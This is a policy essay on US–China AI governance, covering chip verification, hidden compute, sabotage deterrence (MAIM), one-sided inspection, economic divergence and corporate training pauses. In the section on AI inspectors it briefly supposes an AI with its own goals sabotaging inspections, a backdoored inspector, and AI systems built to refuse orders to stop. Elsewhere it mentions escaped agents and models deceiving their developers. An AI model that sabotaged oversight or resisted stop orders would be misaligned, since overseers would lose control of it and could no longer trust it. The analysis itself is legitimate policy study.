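Under Plan A, the United States and China would first tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to ship only to licensed customers, and each country would send auditors to the other's factories. They would trace existing chips through customer records and the high power use of large data centres, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of them. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed sites and install monitoring equipment, which Alexander expects to take one to two years to develop. From the early 2030s, companies could train stronger models up to the common ceiling. During the pause from 2035 to 2040, AI systems as capable as top human experts would work on how to make superintelligence safe.

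A small secret project would eventually take the lead if everyone else stopped, but it would fall behind if monitored AI kept improving. Replying to comments on its announcement, the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might give one during a long shutdown. A critic replied that Plan A would also fill the world with data centres and robots, which a government with a secretly superior AI could seize and use at once. That objection is strongest during the five-year pause, when monitored AI would stop improving while the secret project continued.

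### Inspection without a bargain

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A solves the wrong problem. Both governments may fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who should be ahead, who sets the ceiling and how to share the gains. Plan A would attract China by offering it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Better inspections would not settle this dispute, because they show only whether a country is keeping its promises.

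The same difficulty appears in the third table of the section on race models, where the optimistic leader prefers to race even if it trusts the follower completely. Plan A avoids it by assuming that several shocks like Mythos frighten the American government into wanting a slowdown. Alexander adds that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind. Both points are plausible, but the first requires the American government to change its mind, which no verification system can make it do.

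Friedman also doubts that verification can remove the need for trust, because each side would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He notes that the plan would put about 99% of the world's AI compute under monitoring in roughly three years, although the AI Futures Project itself reports that important work has not started or is behind schedule. The project estimates a chance of about 48% that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, and the agreement would have to last about eleven, from the first deal in 2029 to the restart in 2040.

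Work on verification should not wait for a political bargain. Harack argues that investing in verification now can make later agreements possible by lowering their cost and the security risks of inspection. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, equipment that reveals compliance and little else would make a deal safe for both countries in cases where older methods would not. Such equipment would help only if both governments already preferred a deal to a race, but without it they might fail to reach a deal even then.

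Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections of declared civilian sites and concessions that either side could reverse. This approach suits a takeoff that lasts years, because each step could build confidence for the next. If a takeoff lasted months, the two governments might complete only the first step and still be negotiating the limits that mattered.

### Better algorithms and the hidden 1.5%

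A limit on compute works only as long as dangerous AI needs a lot of it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so developers can reach the same capability a year later with a sixth of the compute. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips would need to make them 67 times as productive to match its whole original stock. At a sixfold gain each year, that would take ln(67)/ln(6), or about 2.3 years.

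The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence and a decisive advantage. One reader was baffled that it should take so long, when an open race would finish the same work in about a year. The project replied that a secret programme would have far too little compute for research. It assumes about 500,000 hidden H100 equivalents, compared with about 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, of which about half would be doing AI research. (Half a million is 1.5% of China's chips if China has a sixth of the world's total.)

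Gan's square-root rule suggests that a project with a 200th of the compute would do research at about a 14th of the speed, so progress that took everyone else a year would take it about 14 years. The sixfold yearly gain comes from thousands of researchers running experiments on very large numbers of chips, and a hidden project could not produce it alone. The estimate of 2.3 years assumes that the rest of the world keeps making these discoveries and that the hidden project gets all of them.

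The result therefore depends on how well an agreement slows algorithmic progress in the open.

| Yearly gain available to the hidden project | Years for 1.5% of a country's chips to match its original stock | Years for 500,000 chips to match an original 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 2.4 times (half as fast) | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 times | 10.4 | 14.8 |

If the project matched the original stock, it would still have research to do before reaching superintelligence, but its pace would no longer be a serious obstacle.

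Plan A tries to limit the gain by having capability grow mainly through more monitored chips. Companies would have to publish their methods, which would reduce the profit from inventing new ones but also make every new method available to a hidden project. According to one commenter, a member of the AI Futures Project conceded on a podcast that the slowdown would have to come mostly from regulation rather than openness. Another critic, who imagined an American regulator with 200 staff and dozens of other complaints to handle, doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If that is right, the middle row of the table applies, and a decade of safety looks too optimistic.

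Better algorithms would also weaken MIRI's fixed threshold. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations could do after 2.6 years what now takes 10²⁶. To keep the permitted capability constant, the Executive Council would have to divide the limit by six every year. After 2.6 years the limit would be 10²², which 16 H100s can reach in two weeks, and inspectors would have to look for clusters as small as a university laboratory's. This is why MIRI would restrict research as well as chips. Because inspecting chip factories would not reveal new algorithms, enforcing the research restrictions would depend mainly on interviews, whistleblowers and other human sources.

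A fast takeoff would shorten all these periods. If AI made algorithmic research ten times as fast, the 2.3 years in the table would become about 12 weeks. An agreement reached before AI does most of the research would slow the discovery of new methods, but a later one would have to stop methods from spreading after many people already knew them.

### Models already released and countries outside the deal

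Inspectors cannot recall an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, once people have downloaded it. Under an agreement signed in December 2026, models only about three months behind the public frontier would have been outside all monitoring. A hidden project could start from such a model and skip most of the original training. A critic of Plan A also warned that newly published methods might make old open-weight models dangerous.

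Plan A would keep the weights of new models secret, so the number of models in circulation would stop growing. This would restrict China more than the United States, because Chinese companies release many of their strongest models openly. Counting chips would still help limit what people can do with the models already in circulation. Anyone can copy these models, but running a million copies at once takes a great many chips, so a small hidden site could use a powerful model but could not replace a whole research industry.

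Other countries matter because they could continue the race or supply someone who did. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. Their coalition would offer other countries security and access to AI, press those that refused with sanctions and visa bans, and disrupt dangerous projects if that failed. Alexander thinks other countries do not strictly need to take part, because none of them could do much with AI on its own. Under Plan A they would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it created.

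That view underestimates the countries that supply the chips. Friedman lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the European Union among those with their own interests and bargaining power. Taiwan is the hardest case, because joint control of the supply would put Chinese auditors inside its chip factories. Taiwan would have reason to fear what they might learn, and Beijing would be reluctant to ask permission from a government it does not recognise. The United States and China could not settle this without Taiwan, and a takeoff of months would leave little time to bring it into the talks.

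## What happens if one country gets far ahead

Limits on AI development are effective only while each country can still respond if the other cheats. This section covers the case where there is no limit, or one has collapsed, and one country reaches AGI while the other is many months behind. On present evidence the United States is more likely to be ahead, but the arguments would be much the same if China were.

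### What the leader still wants, and the follower's choices

A country with AGI would still need its rival's cooperation. It would want the rival to leave its data centres alone and not to rush into a dangerous takeoff, which in Gan's simulations cancels almost all the benefit of a pause. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the two countries may share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from individuals and small groups, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

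The leader would also want to trade, because most of the world's workers and factories would be outside its borders. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) predicts that getting the most value out of AGI would mean using it to direct production there.

The follower could accept second place, try to catch up, steal the leader's models, sabotage them, threaten war or bargain for a share. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, suggests that China might be content to accept second place and let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to put the technology to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to copy. A RAND paper on resilience adds that a country that loses the initial race could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the accidents and disruption AI causes.

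This strategy works only while the follower can copy the leader. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, the forum version of Forethought's essay, thinks leaks would mostly stop once AI did the research, because no employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could join the team. Distillation would also end if the leader kept its best models to itself. A follower that could no longer copy would have to choose between sabotage, war and a bargain while it was still strong enough to attempt any of them.

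### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Neither country attempts to dominate because each knows that the other would disable its project before it succeeded.

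Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop an AI project before it can do harm. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

The sabotage would escalate in steps, beginning with spying on the rival's project. A government could then covertly disrupt the project, for instance by having insiders or hackers tamper with a training run so that the model turned out worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then fire missiles at the site. The last step would be a wider conflict.

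The threat of sabotage can deter only if each government can see the other's projects, both know roughly what would provoke an attack, and the sites stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose that governments explain the steps of escalation to each other, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. Joint off-switches could eventually reduce the need for sabotage.

The sites are vulnerable today. Large data centres give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. They add that better protection would take time and money away from the race.

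### Can the follower tell when to act?

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research and development with no human involvement, as distinct from today's AI-assisted research. But the change from one to the other is gradual. OpenAI's agents already finish many short research tasks unaided, and the company is working towards a fully automated researcher. A foreign intelligence agency would find it hard to tell when the company had crossed the line.

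The critic David Abecassis objects that a recursion could take days to weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that if it turned out to be faster, inspections could support earlier lines with a wider safety margin. Gan's takeoff partly supports both sides, because it is slow at first and very fast at the end. The follower would have time to act in the first year but little proof that it needed to, and by the time it had the proof, little time would be left. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum essay, suggests that governments may recognise the decisive moment only in hindsight.

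Waiting for clear evidence is therefore risky, but so is acting on weak evidence. Suppose an intelligence agency reviews its evidence every month and has a 3% chance each time of wrongly deciding that the rival has crossed the line. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 52%. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his co-authors raised this danger of premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections would reduce it. That is fair for the version with inspections, but a version that relied on spies alone would keep most of the danger.

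Inspectors would also lack the kind of evidence that settled nuclear disputes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside, though a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will do harm or has begun to improve itself.

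### Would sabotage work, and would it deter?

Rehman et al. also point out that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as a state whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 more than giving up, and the project has a 10% chance of surviving sabotage. The state will press on unless failure is at least 11 worse than giving up, because a 10% chance of gaining 100 offsets a 90% chance of losing 11.1. To deter the state, the threat must therefore include something worse than the loss of the project, which means escalating further.

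Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage may choose slower and safer methods, or move money from research to protection. If it ignores every warning, its rivals will at least know its intentions. This defence is reasonable but more modest than the name implies, since the malfunction is no longer assured and the benefit is a delay.

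Sabotage might delay the leading country only briefly. Under Gan's square-root rule, destroying half of a country's chips would slow its research by only 29%. If the United States has 16 times as much compute as China, it would have to lose about 94% of that compute to fall level with China. A raid that stopped all American research for three months would let the trailing country in Gan's model close only about two fifths of a six-month gap. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could also cut off the supply of advanced chips for months or years, but a takeoff lasting months would run mostly on chips already installed.

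Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that MAIM could be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, partly because victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can deter without attribution, since a state that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it. But Mueller notes that the threat of retaliation has little effect on a saboteur who expects to remain hidden. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage either, because a state that is losing the race would gladly give up its own weaker programme to damage a stronger one.

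The two countries also have to decide how well to protect their data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against protection so strong that a rival would see it as a drastic escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would instead deter attacks by making the American AI industry resilient enough to carry on after one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

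Resilience is a good policy when two countries have similar AI capabilities, because it protects both from a surprise. When one country is far ahead, resilience takes away the follower's less drastic options without reducing its fear. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, which is more promising because it gives the follower a reason not to want to attack.

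### What a communication channel does to these threats

Open threats are safer when the two governments talk to each other. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations, and they want continuing talks in which each government explains how it would respond to particular developments. The AI dialogue agreed in September 2026 could serve this purpose. Mueller adds that a rival can safely come right up to a precise line, whereas an imprecise one may keep the rival further away. A sensible compromise would be for the governments to discuss openly which activities alarm them but leave their exact responses uncertain.

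Covert sabotage, by contrast, weakens the incident channel. Suppose a cooling failure ruins a training run in Texas. An American official uses the channel to ask whether China was responsible, and a Chinese official says no. If both governments regard secret sabotage as a normal way to keep the peace, the Americans have little reason to believe that denial. They would have just as little reason to believe the same official's warning a month later about a Chinese AI agent that really had escaped.

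The two governments could agree never to discuss suspected sabotage on the incident channel. Each would have to refuse every question about it, even when it had done nothing, because otherwise a refusal would amount to a confession. This would keep false denials off the channel but would also leave the cause of the failure in Texas unexplained.

Mueller advises the leading country not to publicly exaggerate how much power AGI could give it, since a trailing country's decision to attack depends on how much power it believes the leader would gain. Trump's statement that "whoever wins SI wins" goes against this advice.

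### One-sided inspection

Scher and Thiergart, writing in 2024, describe a bargain the United States and China might strike if the United States were far ahead. In their scenario, set in early 2026, an American company working with the US government builds AI that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and nobody has stolen the model. China fears an intelligence explosion and threatens war if development continues. To avoid a war that could turn nuclear, the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Monitoring applies mostly to the United States because China has little compute. China might also receive the previous generation of models, or a share of the income from American growth.

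Inspecting one country is simpler than inspecting two, and it addresses the follower's main fear. The agreement in the scenario would also give the threat a clear trigger, because both countries would know what counted as a violation. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the 2025 collection, distinguishes a threat to enforce defined safety standards from a pre-emptive strike, which becomes more likely when no such standards exist.

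However, nearly all of the disadvantages would fall on the leader. Chinese inspectors could learn methods that helped China catch up, and China could keep developing its own models in the meantime. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that is sceptical of such deals, says China benefits from slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. In Gan's model, China catches up a year after American development halts completely. It would take longer if American development only slowed, but inspections would still have to cover China well before the two countries were equal.

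The bargain would also last only as long as China's threat of war did. If the United States used the time to protect its data centres or improve its missile defences, it would have less reason to keep letting inspectors in. A one-sided agreement would therefore have to limit those defences too, or give China something it could keep if the agreement ended.

### Which promises and transfers would hold

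A leading country's promise to share later is weak because the country may have little reason to keep it when the time comes (the commitment problem). What the country hands over beforehand is more reliable, though some things are easier to take back than others.

| Offer | Could the leader take it back? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of an older model | No | The model soon falls behind, and others might steal or misuse it |
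| Chips on the follower's territory | Only with a remote off-switch | They speed up the follower's own AI research |
| Use of the newest models as an online service | Yes, at once | The follower comes to depend on the leader |
| A yearly share of income | Yes, by not paying | Its value depends on the leader's future goodwill |
| Restraint in missile defence | Yes, but building defences takes time | It protects the follower's survival, not its prosperity |

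Chips would be the strongest of these, because the follower could use them for whatever it needed as circumstances changed. For the same reason, the leader would be least willing to give them up. The leader would lose less by handing over older models, but these would quickly lose value in a takeoff.

Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards give the leader leverage over the follower, but give the follower none over the leader. A transfer made at the start protects the follower if the leader breaks its promises, but gives the follower no reason to keep its own. A durable deal would need both, such as a stock of chips delivered at the start and continuing access to newer models.

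Wealth after AGI could make promises easier to keep. An economy that grew by 150% a year would be about 9,500 times its original size after ten years, and one per cent of its income would be about 95 times what the country earns today. The leading country could therefore make the other extraordinarily rich at trivial cost, so even a mild wish to avoid trouble might be enough to persuade it to pay. But governments also care about relative power, and the follower could spend the money on weapons or on its own AI.

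A joint project would avoid later transfers, because both countries would have the model from the start. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends a shared programme under multilateral oversight. The country hosting the data centres could still seize them, so each country would have to host enough of the hardware that neither would gain much from a seizure.

These arrangements are easier to negotiate before one country gets far ahead. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that people cannot leave for a well-behaved superintelligence to work out later.

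### What nuclear weapons preserve

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed conflict between great powers from a wrestling match into an auction. In a wrestling match, the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. In an auction, each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the issue. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but invading it would be extremely dangerous.

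If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the follower can still resist demands on its most important interests, however rich the leader becomes. Fearon adds that new weapons still need factories, training and thousands of practical decisions, which would give the follower time to adapt. On this view, China would have no need to attack American data centres, and the central premise of MAIM would be wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that a country with superintelligence might develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence. The two positions imply opposite policies, and nobody can test either in advance.

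North Korea's nuclear weapons have kept its government in power but have not brought it a share of its neighbours' wealth. A threat of nuclear war is believable when a country is trying to avoid conquest, but much less so when it wants a tenth of a rival's income. The follower's arsenal would therefore protect its independence, but its share of the gains from AGI would depend on trade, copying and whatever it had secured beforehand.

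### When the two economies grow apart

The gap between two countries can keep widening for years after both have AGI. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%. The ratio of the larger to the smaller is multiplied by 2.5/2 = 1.25 each year, so after ten years the leader's economy is 1.25¹⁰, or about nine, times as large as the follower's. The follower is also about 1,000 times richer than when it started, so its people may be far better off even as its government loses influence. If the follower had matched the leader's growth rate after three years, the leader's economy would have stayed only about twice as large.

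Growth rates like these are speculative, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Its essay explains how the gap could nevertheless open. If output can buy more AI and robots, which produce more output, growth itself accelerates and the larger economy accelerates first. The essay uses this equation, in which Y₀ is the economy's size at the start and k sets the strength of the feedback:

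Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Take economies of 60 and 40, with k set so that they begin by growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger is 1.5 times the size of the smaller at the start, 2.25 times after ten years and six times after 15. (The equation gives infinite output soon afterwards, so it can only describe a limited period.)

Trade weakens this effect because the rest of the world could form a larger bloc and outgrow the leader. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output to pull away, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%.

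The strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries would copy its technology. American companies would compete to sell their technology abroad, and buyers could take robots and chips apart to see how they work. Forethought thinks a leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading, most likely with the United States and its allies extending their chip controls. Such controls would help a pause last longer in Gan's model, but over a decade they would also weaken cooperation by taking away the follower's best reason to accept second place.

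Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models when an early lead fades and when it feeds on itself. Leads in technology and in its use normally shrink as others catch up. But better technology spreads faster, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. If hardware is plentiful, the lead grows by itself when:

b × r > c × d

Here b is how strongly wider use improves the technology, r is how strongly better technology increases use, and c and d are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would otherwise close. If both rates are 20% a year, the right side is 0.04, so the lead can become permanent with b and r each just over 0.2, even without an intelligence explosion.

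Sytsma ran thousands of simulations, and the two economies converged in about a fifth of them. When the leader had a six-month head start, its income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 45 to 53% of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for how strongly AI progress reinforces itself. Almost two thirds of the values in that range are positive, and positive values produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model also leaves out war and loss of control.

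Its results on timing are more useful. Sytsma lets the follower act once the leader's income is five times its own. "Denial" restricts the leader's access to chips, its growth in computing capacity and its technical progress, while "containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevents.

| Policy | If AI progress reinforces itself | If it does not |
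|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When AI progress reinforces itself, strong denial works about a quarter of the time if it begins early, and rarely if it begins late. It is also hard to see how China could restrict the chips of a country that has more and better ones. A follower that understood these results would pressure the leader early, and would turn to sabotage if it saw no acceptable bargain.

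### AI as inspector or guarantor

AI could make agreements easier to check. An AI inspector could read a company's secret code, report only whether the company complied, and delete what it had seen. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts that AI will be very good at monitoring and verification, and that objective tests could confirm compliance without exposing technical details. Such checks would remove much of the conflict between openness and security that has made arms control rare.

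Both countries would have to trust the inspector, though, and the more advanced one could hide instructions in it that the other couldn't find. The leader could also use its AI to defeat the rest of the inspection system. Scher and Thiergart note that planners today treat an operation with 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion as the worst threat to a data centre. A country with AGI might attack with the equivalent of 100,000 experts. Security built into chips would be especially vulnerable because it is slow to replace. An AI system with goals of its own might also sabotage the inspections it was supposed to carry out, even if neither government intended it.

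A less capable inspector would be safer. The two countries could train a fairly simple model together before a takeoff, let each side's experts try to deceive it, and use it only for narrow checks. It would eventually become too weak to catch the leader's best systems, but it could help in the early months, when an agreement could achieve the most.

Getting the leader to keep a promise is harder than checking whether it has. Forethought mentions that countries might use AI to make credible commitments, but does not explain how. The AI systems that run the leader's data centres could, for example, deliver the follower's share automatically and refuse orders to stop. The follower would need proof that these were the systems it had examined, which sealed hardware might one day provide. Even then, the leader could build new data centres run by systems that would obey such orders. In another of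 Scher and Thiergart's scenarios, even a superhuman AI needs trust, political support and time to set up a global monitoring system.

### If both countries arrive together

In the last chapter of the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. That would remove several of the problems above. The United States and China could inspect each other, neither would have to rely on the other's promises, and each could respond to sabotage with sabotage of its own. The gap between their economies would also be less likely to widen.

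If the two countries stay nearly equal, they still face the dangers of a close race, in which rivals cut corners and whoever breaks an agreement immediately takes the lead. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which both governments race despite knowing that the technology is unsafe, because they fear losing the race more. The commentary goes too far in treating this as rational however high the risk. If both governments feared losing control of AI enough, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did (a "stag hunt" in game theory), so both could do so.

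Even if the two countries arrive together, they may not stay level. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that the first country to automate AI research could leap ahead even if its lead were only months. If the pace of research doubled every three months, as in the example at the start, a country that began one month behind would after a year be behind by 14 months of work at the old pace. The two countries would stay level only if they also agreed to slow down, and they would have to agree in the first weeks, while each could still believe that it might be the one to fall behind.

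## Whether each government can keep its promises at home

Private developers do most of the frontier AI research in both the United States and China, so the two governments would have to restrain companies to slow it down together. An agreement would be only as reliable as each government's ability to bind its own developers, agencies and future leaders. An American president needs a law, an emergency power or the companies' consent to stop a training run. But if the government did order a halt, courts, reporters and thousands of employees would make it hard for a company to disobey in secret. China's Communist Party can order a halt without passing a law, but it could also secretly withdraw the order.

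### What developers have to report

The incident channel depends on domestic reporting rules. In October 2023, President Biden created the beginnings of a federal reporting duty by ordering developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs and safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has since largely stalled in Congress.

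California has filled part of the gap with SB 53, which has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. China's nearest equivalent is a set of general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025. Separate rules from 2023 require generative AI providers to report illegal content.

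| | California's SB 53 | China's cybersecurity incident rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the largest AI models | Anyone who operates a network in China |
| What counts | Mainly events that kill or injure people, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise the risk of catastrophe | Attacks, faults and other events that seriously damage networks or data |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Four hours for most operators, one for critical infrastructure |
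| Who receives the report | The state's emergency services office, or the police and similar authorities in urgent cases | The internet regulator's local offices, or the sector's regulator and the police for critical infrastructure |

In the earlier example of an American agent that breaks into a hospital in Chengdu, the hospital would have to report within hours. The American company might not have to report at all, because an intrusion that injured nobody may not meet California's definition. If the intrusion did meet it, the company would have up to 15 days to report to a state office, which could pass the report to Washington but would not have to. If a Chinese agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, China's rules would help just as little, because they cover damage to networks in China. Neither government reliably learns of accidents that its own developers cause abroad, which are the kind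 the incident channel is for.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not close this gap. Trump and six technology executives signed it on 29 September, four days after Xi's state visit ended. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control: a company monitors its models, has an internal team check the monitoring, brings in an outside evaluator, and appoints a board committee to receive the reports. None of the four involves reporting to the government. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable.

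Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a federal law requiring companies to disclose serious incidents publicly. That would help, though a reporting law can produce paperwork from which officials learn little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept another "for real".

### What companies have done without a treaty

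In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that each company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research.

Companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own several times. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security for its model weights and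 better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because its other research continues. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. According to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doing this throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period causes a longer delay than the pretraining pause because it slows the feedback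 loop in which AI models help develop more capable ones.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland's two estimates of the resulting delay are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months. If China did not slow down at all, the longer delay would use up 58% to 83% of a six-month American lead. The real loss would be smaller, because Chinese developers would also have less to copy. Even so, a country can't go much further than this alone without giving up its lead.

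Amodei and Lifland disagree about pausing AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so probably requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, in part to show Beijing that it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail.

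A pause can impress Beijing only if Beijing can see that it is happening. A sceptical blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. The best evidence that the delay is real may be the company's share prospectus of 26 October, which already mentioned it as a risk to investors, because a false statement there could bring legal penalties. The blogger also notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds were buying them that day anyway. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's safety campaign as a way to strengthen its market position and argues that an arrangement of this kind would work only if both countries took part. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry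 needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised pauses.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on a common limit to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and raise it only when they can show adequate safeguards. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive cost of its September pause as a reason for common standards. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had outlined the idea on 22 November without naming a first limit or a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Companies can compare perplexity scores, but later stages of training can make a model much better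 at hacking or research without improving its perplexity, so a limit would need other tests as well.

Antitrust law may prevent American companies from agreeing on such a limit. On 18 September four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. They cite a 12 September essay in which Amodei called for coordinated restraint, and public endorsements of the idea by Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis the same day. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and object only to companies agreeing to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*.

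Good intentions may be a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that price competition would endanger the public. Amodei had already written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging", and he asked for a narrow government waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that the work need not wait for a waiver (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). A limit set by Congress would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than agreeing with one another. Until then, the legally safest restraint for American companies is the kind each chooses alone, which so far amounts to days or weeks.

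### Chip controls and copied models

On 16 November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close a gap in American chip controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips but let them rent those chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to ship such chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100s. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. The control can apply to chips already installed if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

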